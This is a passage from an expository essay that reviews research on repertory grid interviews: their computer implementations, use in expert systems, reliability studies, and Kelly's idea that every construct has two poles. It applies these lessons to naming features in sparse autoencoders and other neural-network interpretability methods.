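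A low correlation can also mislead. Many people think the middle of "extrovert–introvert" is best. If someone likes moderate people most and dislikes both extremes equally, the correlation between that construct and "likeable–unlikeable" could be zero, even though the extrovert–introvert rating completely determines the likeability rating.

### Programs that conduct the interview

By the late 1970s, researchers had begun using computers to conduct the interviews. *On Becoming A Personal Scientist* (Shaw, 1980) describes a set of programs for this purpose. The best known, PEGASUS, collected the poles and ratings and analysed the grid as people filled it in, showing them which constructs or elements they were treating alike. Shaw saw this feedback as a way for people to learn about their own thinking, but Yorke worried that it could also change what they said next.

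Another version, PEGASUS-BANK, compared a person's constructs with a stored grid from an expert. A program called SOCIOGRIDS searched for constructs that members of a group shared. It compared ratings instead of words, so it could match two people's constructs even if they used different names for the same distinction. In one study at a knitwear factory, nine people, from inspectors to the divisional manager, each gave their own constructs for the same list of garment faults, and the program compared the results.

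Artificial intelligence researchers then used much the same technique to build expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning, usually with if–then rules. Someone had to get those rules from the specialist, and by 1983 a leading textbook was calling this the bottleneck in building such systems. The engineers who interviewed the experts knew much less about the subject, and the words that experts used with a novice were often not precise enough for solving problems.

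A grid gave the two sides a structured way to work. As Gaines and Shaw recount in *Personal Construct Psychology and the Cognitive Revolution*, their program ENTAIL derived rules from the ratings. In the small grid above, every text with a rating of 1 or 2 for "formal" also has a 1 or 2 for "impersonal". The reverse is not true, because the safety notice is impersonal but only moderately formal. The grid therefore supports the rule "if formal, then impersonal" but not its converse, a difference in direction that a correlation cannot show. (The marriage vows would break this rule too.)

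John Boose at Boeing built on this work in his Expertise Transfer System, which he presented in 1984. Neuron Data later sold a grid tool, NEXTRA, alongside its expert-system software. In the systems that Gaines and Shaw worked on, the expert checked the program's conclusions on real cases, corrected the wrong ones and added them to the grid. The rules could then be derived again and tested on more cases.

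Some evidence suggested that grids could bring out knowledge experts had never put into words. Gaines and Shaw collected grids from people with different amounts of accounting experience and compared the grids with seven distinctions from an established method for setting up business accounting systems. The experts' grids contained these distinctions, even though the experts had no explicit knowledge of the method.

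A later experiment measured how much the choice of elements matters. Gaines took an existing dataset, added errors and irrelevant constructs to copies of it, and counted how many cases a grid needed on average before the resulting system gave only correct answers:

| Cases in the grid | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Stereotypical cases | 6 |
| Carefully selected cases | 18 |
| Randomly selected cases | 90 |
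| Cases with 25% errors | 326 |
| Cases with five irrelevant constructs | 641 |
| Cases with 10% errors and one irrelevant construct | 1,970 |

The exact numbers apply only to that dataset, but they vary widely. A few well-chosen cases were as useful as 90 random ones, and a single irrelevant construct made the task much harder when the data also contained errors. Gaines and Shaw think experts could build complex systems from surprisingly small grids because they tended to enter only typical cases and the constructs that mattered. A researcher who builds a grid for an unfamiliar feature doesn't yet know which cases are typical or which constructs matter.

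Gaines and Shaw eventually stopped extracting rules. They found that comparing a new case directly with the cases already in the grid was simpler and more powerful. This suited an expert system, which only had to give the right answer. It would help less with naming a feature, because a table can predict the feature's activations well without providing a name for it.

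## How reliable are the constructs that people give?

Interviews can produce useful names only if the answers depend mostly on the thing described, rather than on the day, the triad or the wording of the question. Psychologists have tested this with people since the 1950s. Repertory grids have no single reliability figure, because elements, constructs and rating scales differ from one study to the next. The studies also measure four kinds of reliability, which can differ within the same grid: whether a person gives the same constructs on a second occasion, whether they rate the elements the same way, whether the constructs keep the same relationships to one another, and whether independent coders sort the constructs into the same categories.

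### Do the same constructs return?

For a master's thesis in 1951, Hunt gave students Kelly's interview with two different lists of roles, and about 70% of their constructs were common to both. Ten years later, Fjeld and Landfield interviewed students twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of constructs was about 0.80, whether or not the students described the same people both times.

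These are good results, but people can repeat the same constructs and still leave out something more important. Yorke collected 27 grids from fourteen science teachers in their probationary year. At the end of the year, their head teachers would decide whether to extend the probation, and a teacher who could not control a class was unlikely to pass. Only two grids contained a construct about discipline, even though Yorke had gently prompted for it. One came from a teacher who could hear a colleague struggling with a noisy class next door. When Yorke interviewed him again in a quiet room at the end of the year, he gave no such construct, although he had just taken a pupil to the deputy head for punishment. He later said he had serious discipline problems. The teachers may have thought Yorke was asking about the aims of science teaching.

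It is also hard to know when to stop asking. A separate test identified each teacher's most important construct. This construct came from the first third of the interview in 8 cases, the middle third in 12 and the final third in 16 (some grids had ties). Chance would give about 12 in each, and differences this small could easily be accidental. But there is no sign that the important constructs come first, so a short interview may well miss them.

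### Do people repeat their ratings?

Fjeld and Landfield also asked students to place 15 acquaintances on 15 constructs. For each acquaintance, a student could choose either pole, "not able to decide" or "not applicable". After two weeks, 83% of the choices were the same.

With rating scales, the size of each change matters too. Yorke measured stability by comparing the total change with the largest change possible:

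$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum |x_2 - x_1|}{\sum m(x_1)}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the first and second ratings in a cell, and $m(x_1)$ is the furthest a rating could move from $x_1$. On a five-point scale, a 5 can move four points but a 3 can move only two. When the science teachers repeated their ratings after about four days, the median stability was 0.75 at the start of the year and 0.81 at the end.

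Someone who rated at random on both occasions would still have an $S$ of about 0.5, because the average change on a five-point scale would be 1.6 points and the average possible change would be 3.2. A stability of 0.75 is therefore only halfway between guessing and perfect repetition.

People seem to rate familiar, specific elements more consistently. In another of Yorke's comparisons, median stability was 0.87 when teachers rated pupils they knew, 0.83 for specific teaching situations and 0.81 for general ones, although the groups had only nine, seven and four teachers respectively. Bell, Vince and Costigan (2002), in *Which vary more in repertory grid data*, analysed several sets of grids and found that elements often contribute more to the variation in ratings than constructs do. An interviewer who takes great care over the constructs and little over the elements may therefore be neglecting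 the larger source of variation.

One of the most quoted figures for the stability of grids, a correlation of 0.95, comes from a 1976 study by Sperlinger. People rated themselves and eleven others, then did so again with new constructs an average of 7.7 months later. Sperlinger calculated how far each of the others was from the self in the grid and averaged these distances across participants, 25 the first time and 18 the second. The 0.95 is the correlation between the two sets of averages. When calculated separately for each of the 18 people who completed both grids, the correlation averaged only 0.57, and for four of them it was between −0.06 and 0.18.

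Averaging alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose that everyone shares one stable tendency, such as feeling closer to friends than to people who are hard to get along with, and that everything else in their ratings is random. If individual grids correlate at $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between averages of $n$ people:

$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r} = \frac{18 \times 0.57}{1 + 17 \times 0.57} = 0.96$$

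So Sperlinger could have found 0.95 even if nobody had a stable personal pattern beyond the one everyone shares. The 0.57 is more relevant for anyone who plans to rely on a single interview.

### Does the pattern among constructs hold?

Many studies of stability look at the relationships between constructs rather than individual ratings. A grid with eleven constructs has 55 pairs of constructs, each with its own correlation. Donald Bannister, a British clinical psychologist, ranked these correlations in each of two grids, then correlated the two rankings. The result, called a consistency score, is 1 if the order has not changed.

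A person can change many ratings with little effect on this score. If the person decides that the recipe in the grid of six texts is completely formal and impersonal, and changes both ratings from 3 to 1, the correlation between those two constructs only rises from 0.93 to 0.94. Something similar seems to have happened in a psychotherapy group that Fransella and Joyston-Bechal followed for a year. The members' views of one another changed markedly, but the relationships among the constructs they used did not change significantly.

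The score also depends heavily on what people judge. In a 1968 book on grids, Bannister and Mair reported average scores over six weeks for people who ranked either common objects on physical qualities or photographs of strangers on personal qualities. Some people ranked the same items again, and others ranked new items of the same kind.

| Items | Same items again | New items |
|---|---|---|
| 15 common objects | 0.93 | 0.92 |
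| 10 photographs | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 15 photographs | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Bannister and Mair thought that ranking 15 faces required finer distinctions than people could make. Yorke's explanation is that people can tell little about character from a photograph. A few faces stand out and keep their ranks, while those in the middle change rank almost at random, and a longer list has more faces in the middle. Under either explanation, the same kind of construct can look stable or unstable depending on how clearly the elements show the quality in question.

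Differences between people are just as large. Gathercole and colleagues (1970) tested 53 people twice in a single session and found a median score of 0.72, with individual scores ranging from 0.08 to 0.91. Across all these studies, Yorke put typical stability at about 0.60, both for repeated grids and for grids with new elements, and judged this too low to support conclusions from one grid. A 1977 review by Fransella and Bannister gave a higher typical range of 0.60 to 0.80.

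Smith (2000), in *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, found greater stability over a longer period. Twenty primary school teachers completed grids at three points in a year. The pattern among their constructs had an average stability of 0.77 over twelve months, on a measure that usually gives values close to Bannister's. The grids' focus on one limited subject and the teachers' familiarity with it may both have helped.

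A low score can also result from a clerical error. In one of ten pairs of grids that Yorke examined, a teacher had almost certainly reversed the scale for one of eleven constructs. The reversal affected 10 of the 55 correlations and lowered the consistency score to 0.50. Removing that construct raised the score to 0.96, but it raised Yorke's own measure, which compares ratings cell by cell, only from 0.84 to 0.89.

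### Do coders sort constructs alike?

To compare constructs from many people, researchers sort them into categories such as "moral" or "emotional". Two coders will agree on some constructs by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of constructs on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Green (2004), in *Personal Construct Psychology and Content Analysis*, reviewed the main coding schemes:

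| Scheme | Constructs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Landfield, 32 categories | 347 from Landfield's own collection | 0.72 |
| Landfield, 32 categories | New constructs | 0.65 |
| Feixas, 45 categories | Original test | 0.95 |
| Feixas, 45 categories | Later study | 0.89 |
| Feixas, with added categories | Later study | 0.74 |
| Green, 19 categories | 316 about the release of security patients | 0.73 |

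Some of these values overstate reliability. The 0.72 for Landfield's scheme comes from the three coders left after the researcher dropped three others as unreliable. In the study with a kappa of 0.89, the coders could not agree on how to code 12.4% of the constructs. Green got 0.82 in a trial with ten grids, but only 0.73 when three new coders worked through the full set.

The kappa of 0.95 is harder to accept, because raw agreement on the same test was 0.87. Green calls the higher kappa somewhat surprising, but kappa can never exceed raw agreement, so the two numbers cannot describe the same set of decisions. One may be for the scheme's six broad areas and the other for its 45 categories.

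*Fidelidade da versão em Português do Sistema de Classificação dos Construtos Pessoais* (Rodrigues, Rosário and Ribeiro, 2013) tested the same scheme more recently, on 448 constructs from 32 first-year university students in Portugal. Three judges coded the constructs separately, and the main results come from two of them, whose agreement was excellent. These two disagreed on 46 constructs, or about 10%, and chose different broad areas for only 27 of those. Agreement was much lower for some narrow categories, at 50% for "organised–disorganised" and 21% for "pleasant–unpleasant". All three judges were researchers experienced with the scheme, so newcomers might do worse.

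Coders can agree about as well on constructs from other kinds of interview. *Problematic short drama addiction among Chinese Gen X women* used ZMET, an interview technique based on metaphors, instead of a grid. Two researchers reached a kappa of 0.83 on 471 constructs from 36 people.

Coders can agree closely and still misunderstand the people who gave the constructs. One science teacher told Yorke that some activities "encourage interest", and gave "drollness" as the contrast. Two coders would probably both have filed this under humour. When Yorke asked, the teacher explained that "drollness" meant making science seem like a set of mechanical exercises. People can also mean different things by an ordinary word. Yorke asked 29 college lecturers how likely people with one quality were to have another. For most of them, "conscientious" had no clear link to qualities such as "intelligent" and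 "creative", but five consistently treated it as a sign of dullness.

### What changes with the way of asking?

Two interviewers can get different constructs from the same person by asking in different ways. Most comparisons of these methods are small, and some change more than one thing at once, so it is hard to tell how much the triad itself contributes.

In one experiment, 24 people each completed one grid using triads and another using pairs, in varied order. Both grids had the same eight elements and twelve constructs of the person's own. Triads produced a wider variety of constructs, and the way the constructs were organised also differed somewhat. This is direct evidence in favour of triads, but it comes from one small study, and more varied constructs are not necessarily more accurate.

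Some people find pairs easier than triads. Fjeld and Landfield chose pairs because some clients could not say how two people were alike until they had said how two people differed. Yorke had fewer problems with pairs than with triads when a whole group filled in grids together. Researchers still use both methods. In *Content Analysis of the Construction of Self and Others*, a study of women with bulimia and a comparison group of students, interviewers used pairs and continued until each woman ran out of constructs, after about 32 on average. *Construing motherhood across generations in Taiwan's social transition* used Kelly's triads and stopped at ten constructs. Because the studies had different stopping rules, we can't tell from these numbers which method produces more constructs.

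The wording of the question also matters. In 1971, Epting, Suchman and Nickeson found that people gave more clearly opposed poles when the interviewer asked for the opposite of the likeness than when the interviewer asked how the third element differed. Clearer opposites may make ratings easier to repeat. Resnick and Landfield had found in 1961 that people used constructs with odd or illogical contrasts consistently, but less consistently than those with ordinary opposites.

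Two later experiments found advantages for the difference question. The first compared triads and a difference question with pairs and an opposite question, so either change could have caused the result. The second is more informative because it used triads throughout and varied only the question. Across the two experiments, the difference question led to more differentiated constructs, meaning each person's constructs sorted the elements in more distinct ways. The opposite question produced more constructs with a positive quality at the first pole and a socially undesirable one at the second, which may be because people asked for opposites default to contrasting good with bad.

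Anyone testing triads on features therefore needs to ask the same question in both conditions. Otherwise an improvement could come from asking "how does it differ?", which works just as well with two examples.

The order of the triads seems to matter less. In 1974, Bender tested 60 junior social workers to see how keeping two elements from one triad to the next affected their constructs. Overlapping triads produced more unimportant constructs, but the effect was weak. The reported chi-squared value of 6.5 for 600 constructs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10. Bender defined a construct as important if it had a high weight on the first principal component. This definition may favor constructs that resemble many others in the grid and could class a distinctive one as unimportant.

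There is less evidence on whether the elements in a triad should be similar or dissimilar. The view that dissimilar elements lead to more general constructs rests mainly on interviewers' experience. In a study of a related choice, Stringer (1979) compared two groups of 40 students, one rating roles in the abstract and the other rating actual people who filled them. The first principal component was larger for the abstract roles, so the students made fewer separate distinctions among them. Yorke suggests that a role is vague enough for people to see similarities that would disappear if they thought of someone in particular.

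An interviewer can also supply the constructs instead of eliciting them. Early studies suggested that this was a mistake, but the evidence is mixed. In 1962, Cromwell and Caldwell asked 44 students to rate acquaintances on six of their own constructs and six from other students. The students gave more extreme ratings on their own, which many researchers took as a sign that these constructs meant more to them. But Warr and Coffman found almost no difference in 1970, when 31 students used carefully chosen scales. Extreme ratings also don't always show that a construct is meaningful to the person using it. One teacher in Yorke's study gave many of them, apparently because he wanted to finish the interview quickly.

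Supplied constructs may be easier to repeat. In the study by Gathercole and colleagues, people who used them had higher consistency scores, but those people were psychiatric in-patients and the people who gave their own constructs were not. Either the method or the difference between the groups could explain the higher scores. A person may also repeat a supplied word consistently without meaning what the interviewer meant by it, as the lecturers' use of "conscientious" shows.

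*A Sentence Completion Task for Eliciting Personal Constructs in Specific Domains* (Grice, Burkley and colleagues, 2004) describes a method that does not use triads. A computer showed students twelve unfinished sentences about either mathematics or athletics, such as "While sitting in a mathematics course I feel ___". The students completed each sentence, typed the opposite of their answer, and rated eight people on the scale between the two. The eight included themselves, a friend, someone successful in the subject and someone unsuccessful in it.

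About a week later, the participants repeated the whole task and were free to give different answers. The similarity between the two patterns of people, on a scale where 1 means identical, averaged 0.82 for mathematics and 0.88 for athletics. Part of this probably came from the choice of people, since a successful person and an unsuccessful one are likely to end up far apart whatever the constructs. In a second study, 72 students completed a shorter grid for each subject, and the similarity between their two grids averaged 0.39. This figure is a rough guide to how much similarity the roles alone can produce. The week-to-week figures are well above it, so people can give usable constructs without comparing three things. Grice and colleagues did not include a group that used triads, so these results do not show which method is better.

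### Could a low score mean a changed mind?

Defenders of the grid argue that low stability can reflect real change in the person. Kelly saw people as constantly changing, and Bannister and Mair argued that a good method should detect change as well as stability. If someone falls out with a friend between two interviews, their ratings of the friend ought to change, and a grid that stayed the same would be faulty.

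The interview can also change people's minds, which may explain some of the inconsistency. Respondents told both Yorke and another researcher, Olson, that they hadn't thought of things "that way before". But the people in the study by Gathercole and colleagues repeated their grids within one session, and the lowest score was still close to zero. Someone may have revised their views while answering, but tiredness, carelessness and unclear constructs seem at least as likely to explain that score. The photographs that Bannister and Mair used also stayed the same over six weeks, and people had no further contact with the strangers in them.

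Most of the defence does not apply to a feature of a neural network. Once training is over, the feature's weights are fixed, and the same passage produces the same activation every time. A human interpreter might learn something about the feature between two interviews, but a language model that starts each interview afresh, with its weights unchanged, has no memory of the earlier one. If the model rates the same passages differently on the same construct, the likely causes are randomness in how it generates text or a difference in the prompt.

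Such variation would limit how well the ratings could match the feature. Suppose a model's ratings of a set of passages correlate at 0.60 from one run to the next. Even if the construct described the feature perfectly, the expected correlation between one run's ratings and the true activations could be no higher than $\sqrt{0.60}$, or 0.77. Averaging four runs would raise the reliability to 0.86, by the Spearman–Brown formula, and the limit to 0.93. Averaging reduces only errors that differ from run to run, so it would not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

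A change in the constructs themselves is easier to excuse. Any two of reading, writing and thinking can reasonably be paired against the third, and a model that compares three passages might likewise notice their subject in one run and their grammar in the next. Kelly had no independent record of how his clients saw their friends, so he could not easily tell which of two answers was closer to the truth. A researcher studying a feature has a record of its activations, and can rate new passages on both constructs to see which ratings follow them.

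## Do constructs have two poles, and do features?

Every row of a repertory grid has a label at each end because Kelly believed that every construct has two poles. He called this belief the dichotomy corollary and worded it this way: "A person's construction system is composed of a finite number of dichotomous constructs" (*The dichotomy corollary*, Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, 2003).

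Most features that researchers label have only one measured end. A method that always requires a second pole could therefore produce names for things the feature doesn't represent.

### Opposites, contrasts and absences

Kelly objected to traditional logic's division of everything into things that have a property and things that don't, because the second group mixes relevant cases with irrelevant ones. A rainbow is not trustworthy, for example, but it isn't untrustworthy either. In Kelly's scheme it belongs at neither pole of the trustworthy/untrustworthy construct, because it falls outside the construct's range of convenience.

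People don't always answer in the way this scheme requires. Some give a logical opposite, as in "happy–sad", where both ends are definite states of the same quality. Others only negate the first term, as in "ambitious–not ambitious", which leaves the other end unspecified. Still others give a contrast that matters to them but isn't a standard antonym, such as "ambitious–does not trample on colleagues".

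Even common words have no single opposite. In 1968, Carter and colleagues asked 135 teachers for the opposite of "kind". Forty said "unkind", 39 said "mean", 28 said "cruel", and the other 28 gave 21 different answers. For "rugged", the teachers gave 39 different answers, and the most common, "smooth", came from 44 of them.

Nouns are even harder to fit into two poles. Kelly suggested that the contrast to red hair was white, yellow, brown or black hair, which is a set of alternatives rather than a pole. Yorke makes the same point with metals. Someone who identifies a sample as copper has ruled out gold, silver and iron, but none of these is the opposite of copper. Kelly's clients mostly described people, and adjectives for people often have opposites, but many features respond to particular words or objects, which usually have none.

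### Do people use the poles as ends of one scale?

Kelly offered little evidence for his corollary. He relied on a 1953 study by Lyle, in which students matched words to eight target words that formed four pairs of opposites, such as "cheerful" and "sad". Students who made many mistakes with one target word tended to make many with its opposite. But a student who knew few words about mood would do badly on both "cheerful" and "sad" even if they were two separate ideas.

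A better test presents each pole without its partner. Resnick and Landfield did this in 1961 with constructs from 41 undergraduates. From each student they chose one "logical" construct and one "peculiar" construct, such as "clever–anti-social" or "artistic–happy-go-lucky". The student then picked the ten pairs of adjectives, out of 40, most useful for describing each pole. If two poles belong to one construct, the same pairs should suit both. The choices overlapped more than chance would predict for both kinds of construct, and more for the logical ones. This shows that the poles concern the same subject, but not that they are opposites, since "hot" and "warm" would also pass the test.

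In later studies, people applied each pole separately. In 1967, Mair gave ten medical students four adjectives and asked for the opposite of each. For each of the eight words, each student then chose the ten out of twenty acquaintances it fitted best. If two words were perfect opposites, no acquaintance would appear on both lists. Epting and colleagues used a similar test with 22 people, and Honess asked children to rank their classmates on each pole.

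| Study | Two poles count as opposites if | Constructs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mair (1967) | at most 1 person in 10 is on both lists | 22% |
| Epting and colleagues (1971), difference question | at most 3 people in 11 are on both lists | 57% |
| Epting and colleagues (1971), opposite question | at most 3 people in 11 are on both lists | 73% |
| Honess (1978) | the rankings correlate at −0.83 or lower | 29% |

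These percentages depend heavily on the criterion, and Mair's is probably too strict. If a student knows six kind people, six cruel people and eight who are neither, filling two lists of ten means adding four of the eight neutral people to each. By chance, about two of them (4 × 4 / 8) will be on both lists, so the construct fails even though nobody is both kind and cruel. People also rarely used two poles as if they meant the same thing. This happened with about 5% of constructs in the study by Epting and colleagues and 1% in the study by Honess.

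Whether two words are opposites can also depend on what they describe. In 1965, Green and Goldfried asked 251 undergraduates to rate various concepts on separate scales for "pleasant" and "unpleasant". Students who rated "sin" as more pleasant also tended to rate it as more unpleasant (a correlation of 0.39). Yorke suggests that someone having an affair might find it both exciting and dishonest. In experiments by Mordkoff, half of 28 pairs of supposed opposites did not behave as opposites. For example, students rated both "masculine" and "feminine" as good, pleasant and clean. Heise nevertheless concluded in a 1969 review that most scales of this kind were close enough to having two opposite ends.

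A single rating scale hides these failures. On a five-point scale from "sweet" to "sour", someone might give a 3 to sweet and sour pork because it is both, and to a glass of water because it is neither. Several of Yorke's science teachers used the construct "visual–verbal" and then had to rate practical exercises. Some thought these were both visual and verbal, while others wanted a third category for manual skills. One solution, which Gaines and Shaw built into ENTAIL, is to allow a separate rating at each pole, which distinguishes elements that fit both poles from those that fit neither.

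Kelly's corollary therefore doesn't hold for all constructs. Many do have two usable ends, but an interviewer has to check each construct.

### One-sided and signed features

Most sparse autoencoders rule out a second end by design. The encoder calculates a raw number $u_i$ for each feature, which can be positive or negative, and then replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$z_i = \max(u_i, 0)$$

Raw values of −0.1 and −8 both become zero, so they have the same effect on the autoencoder's output. The training loss doesn't depend on the difference between them, so there is no particular reason for −8 to indicate the opposite of what the feature represents.

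Features are also inactive most of the time. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features and fewer than 60 active at a time, the average feature is inactive on more than 99.95% of tokens. A feature for formal legal language would be inactive on slang, but also on recipes, computer code and most other text.

Some other parts of a network can take both positive and negative values. In the gated layers of models such as Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Steering directions, which researchers use to change a model's behaviour, can be added to its internal state or subtracted from it. The difference-in-means method finds such a direction by taking the model's average state on one set of texts and subtracting its average state on another. Adding the direction moves the model towards the first set, and subtracting it moves the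 model towards the second. If the second set is random text, however, the negative end corresponds only to text in general.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that autoencoders should allow negative activations too. A model may represent a concept such as male versus female along one axis, with the two ends in opposite directions. An autoencoder without negative activations needs a separate feature for each end, or it loses one.

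AbsTopK changes one step of a standard TopK autoencoder. TopK keeps the $k$ largest raw numbers at each token and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK instead keeps the $k$ numbers furthest from zero, along with their signs. If the raw numbers are 5, −4, 3 and −1 and $k$ is 2, TopK keeps 5 and 3, while AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4.

To show the effect, Zhu and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". One AbsTopK feature activated positively on "man" and negatively on "woman". This is a clear case of a feature with two poles, but it is a single example that they chose, and they don't count how many features have a meaningful description at both ends.

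Zhu et al. also compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU, another one-sided design, at two layers in each of four models. AbsTopK usually rebuilt the model's states more accurately. It also had the best score outright in 40 of 48 comparisons on six tests of how well features separate and control concepts. One of these tests measures how far removing a few features corrects a classifier that has learned to confuse gender with profession. AbsTopK scored highest in all eight comparisons on that test, with scores from 0.18 to 0.35 against 0.14 to 0.29 for the other designs. A signed feature may have an advantage here, because removing it removes both ends of the gender axis at once.

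None of these tests measures whether the features are easier to name. Zhu et al. left out automatic label scoring because they doubted its reliability. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that signs effectively double what a dictionary of a given size can represent, so AbsTopK could do well even if most of its features paired unrelated things. In that paper's experiments, AbsTopK rebuilt the states less accurately than TopK in the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. Differences in training may explain the conflict.

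*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) develops a related design with two learned thresholds for each feature. The activation is zero if the raw number falls between the thresholds and keeps the sign of the raw number otherwise, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

### Pairs of opposed features

One-sided autoencoders sometimes represent both ends of an axis anyway. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many of them came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, they gave each feature $i$ a score:

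$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos\left(e_i, e_j\right)\cos\left(d_i, d_j\right)$$

Here $e$ is a feature's encoder vector and $d$ is its decoder direction. If two features are exact opposites, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. (Two identical features would also score 1, but Sun et al. found no duplicates.) Most features that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

These axes seem to belong to the language model. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the frequent features from the model's states and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, the new autoencoder learned far fewer frequent features. But the split into two halves comes from the ban on negative activations, and the pairs disappear in autoencoders that allow them.

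Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains mathematically when such a pair should form. Suppose an autoencoder represents one quantity that takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. It learns a fixed baseline and uses features to represent the distance from it. The sparsity penalty is proportional to the total distance. With a baseline of 0, one feature is enough, and the total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. With a baseline of 2, the autoencoder needs one feature for higher values and another for lower ones, but the total is only 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6, so the pair has a lower penalty.

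Now suppose the values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4. A baseline of 0 gives a total of 5, and a baseline of 1 gives 6, so a single feature is better. In general, the best baseline is the median. If the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, the median is that minimum and all other values lie above it. Otherwise there are values on both sides of the median, and the best solution is an opposed pair.

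This result covers one quantity in an idealised autoencoder with a very small penalty, but it fits the evidence. It predicts that neither feature in a pair will be active more than half the time, and the frequent features in Gemma are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. It also suggests that pairs should be uncommon, since most of the properties features represent are absent from most text. When a pair forms, the dividing line is the median of the training data, which may not be a natural neutral point.

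Two opposite directions don't necessarily have opposite meanings. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an artificial test in which the true features were known in advance. Features 1 and 8 were separate but shared one axis, with opposite signs. The autoencoder unit that matched this axis was active on every sample of feature 1 and on no sample of feature 8, although its direction was almost exactly the reverse of feature 8's (absolute cosine 0.9997). Superposition explains this arrangement, since a network can save space by storing two features at opposite ends of the same axis if they rarely occur together.

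A signed autoencoder could represent two unrelated concepts, such as baseball and tax law, as opposite ends of one feature. This feature would resemble the peculiar constructs that Resnick and Landfield collected. The label "baseball–tax law" would be accurate as long as nobody read it as a scale.

Some pairs of features have poles whose meaning changes with the text. One pair in layer 12 of Gemma seemed to separate facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun et al. amplified each member of such pairs and asked a language model whether the new text was closer to one pole or the other. For this pair, the model rated 4% of cases unclear when it was given examples from the same passage, and 71% when the examples came from other passages. For the ten other pairs in their table, the rates were 2% to 5% with examples from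 the same passage and 53% to 80% with examples from others. These features may mark which of two topics is under discussion, whatever the topics are. A triad drawn from one passage would then produce a label that seemed convincing there but failed on the next passage.

At least one pair behaves much more like a scale. Its combined activation closely follows the entropy of the model's output, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next word. "Uncertain–certain" would be a reasonable label, although someone who read only the passages would probably not guess it.

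### Three worked cases

Suppose that a feature is active only on the word "forever". Its activation is zero on "briefly", just as it is on "sandwich". An explainer would probably still accept "briefly" as the opposite pole because it is an antonym, but the label "forever–briefly" would wrongly suggest that the feature measures duration. Zero activation on "always" and "eternally" is more informative, because it shows that the feature responds to the word rather than its meaning. The label "the word 'forever', but not its synonyms" records that contrast without claiming that the synonyms are an opposite pole.

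Formality is a better candidate for a construct with two poles, since nearly every text has some degree of it. The table pairs the formality ratings of the six texts in the small grid (1 is formal, 5 is casual) with invented activations for three kinds of feature.

| Text | Rating | One-sided "formal" feature | Its opposed partner | Signed feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
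| News report | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Recipe | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety notice | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Love letter | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Message to a friend | 5 | 0 | 8 | −8 |

The signed feature follows the ratings exactly, so both ends of "formal–casual" describe something it represents. The one-sided feature has the same activation on a recipe as on a message to a friend, so labeling its other end "casual" adds nothing to "not formal". Its correlation with the ratings still has a magnitude of 0.85, because the formal texts alone produce most of it. A researcher who saw only that correlation might conclude that the feature had two poles. The right check is to compare casual texts with neutral ones. The one-sided feature's activation is the same on both, but its partner's differs, so a researcher who finds both features can justify a two-ended label for the pair.

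The third case is a feature that is active on open water, in a model of satellite images. The obvious contrast is land, which includes forest, fields, towns and bare ground, and these have little in common except that they are not water. For a triad of two lakes and a forest, the natural answer is "water–trees", but if a car park replaces the forest, the answer becomes "water–paved surface". Both answers describe their own triad correctly, but the second pole comes entirely from the choice of the third image.

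This kind of pole can make the ratings worse. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on an image of a lake and 0 on images of a forest, a field, a town and a desert. On the construct "open water–forest", a rater gives the lake 1, the forest 5 and the other three 3, since they are neither. The correlation between ratings and activations is 0.79 in absolute value. On "open water–no open water", the lake gets 1 and the others get 5, so the correlation is perfect. The rater could instead mark the field, town and desert as outside the range of convenience of "open water–forest". That would restore the perfect correlation, but the row would cover only two of the five images.

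A few images that do not activate the feature would still help to define it by showing where its category ends. Ice, cloud shadows and wet roads can all look like water from above. If none of them activates the feature, "open water, but not ice or shadow" is a more precise label than "open water". A researcher can add more exclusions without placing each one on a scale.

### When should a label have two ends?

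A second pole adds information if activations differ between elements at that pole and neutral elements. A one-sided feature can't meet this condition by itself, because its activation is zero on both kinds of element. The second half of its label can still show where the feature stops, which is useful when the contrast is close to the boundary, but it should be worded as an exclusion.

Signed features and opposed pairs can meet the condition but need a further check. One explainer could describe the positive examples and another the negative ones, without seeing each other's answers. A rater would then apply each description separately to new passages, as Mair's students did with their acquaintances. If many passages fit both descriptions, as "sin" was both pleasant and unpleasant, the two are not ends of one scale. If few do, the descriptions may still be unrelated, like baseball and tax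 law, so it also matters whether passages between the two ends have intermediate amounts of the same quality. The new passages should cover several subjects, since a pair like the one in layer 12 would pass if tested on a single text.

For features such as "forever" and "open water", the procedure needs to accept "absent" as an answer. Kelly's interviewers treated a bare negation as a reason to ask again, and an explainer with the same instructions would keep trying until it invented an opposite.

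## What does contrastive explanation mean in interpretability?

The label "open water, but not ice or shadow" answers the question of why the feature is active on pictures of lakes rather than pictures of ice. Philosophers call this kind of answer a contrastive explanation. Interpretability researchers use "contrastive" for at least three tasks: explaining a model's decision, finding a feature and naming a feature. A method that does one of these well may not help with the others.

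### Why this rather than that?

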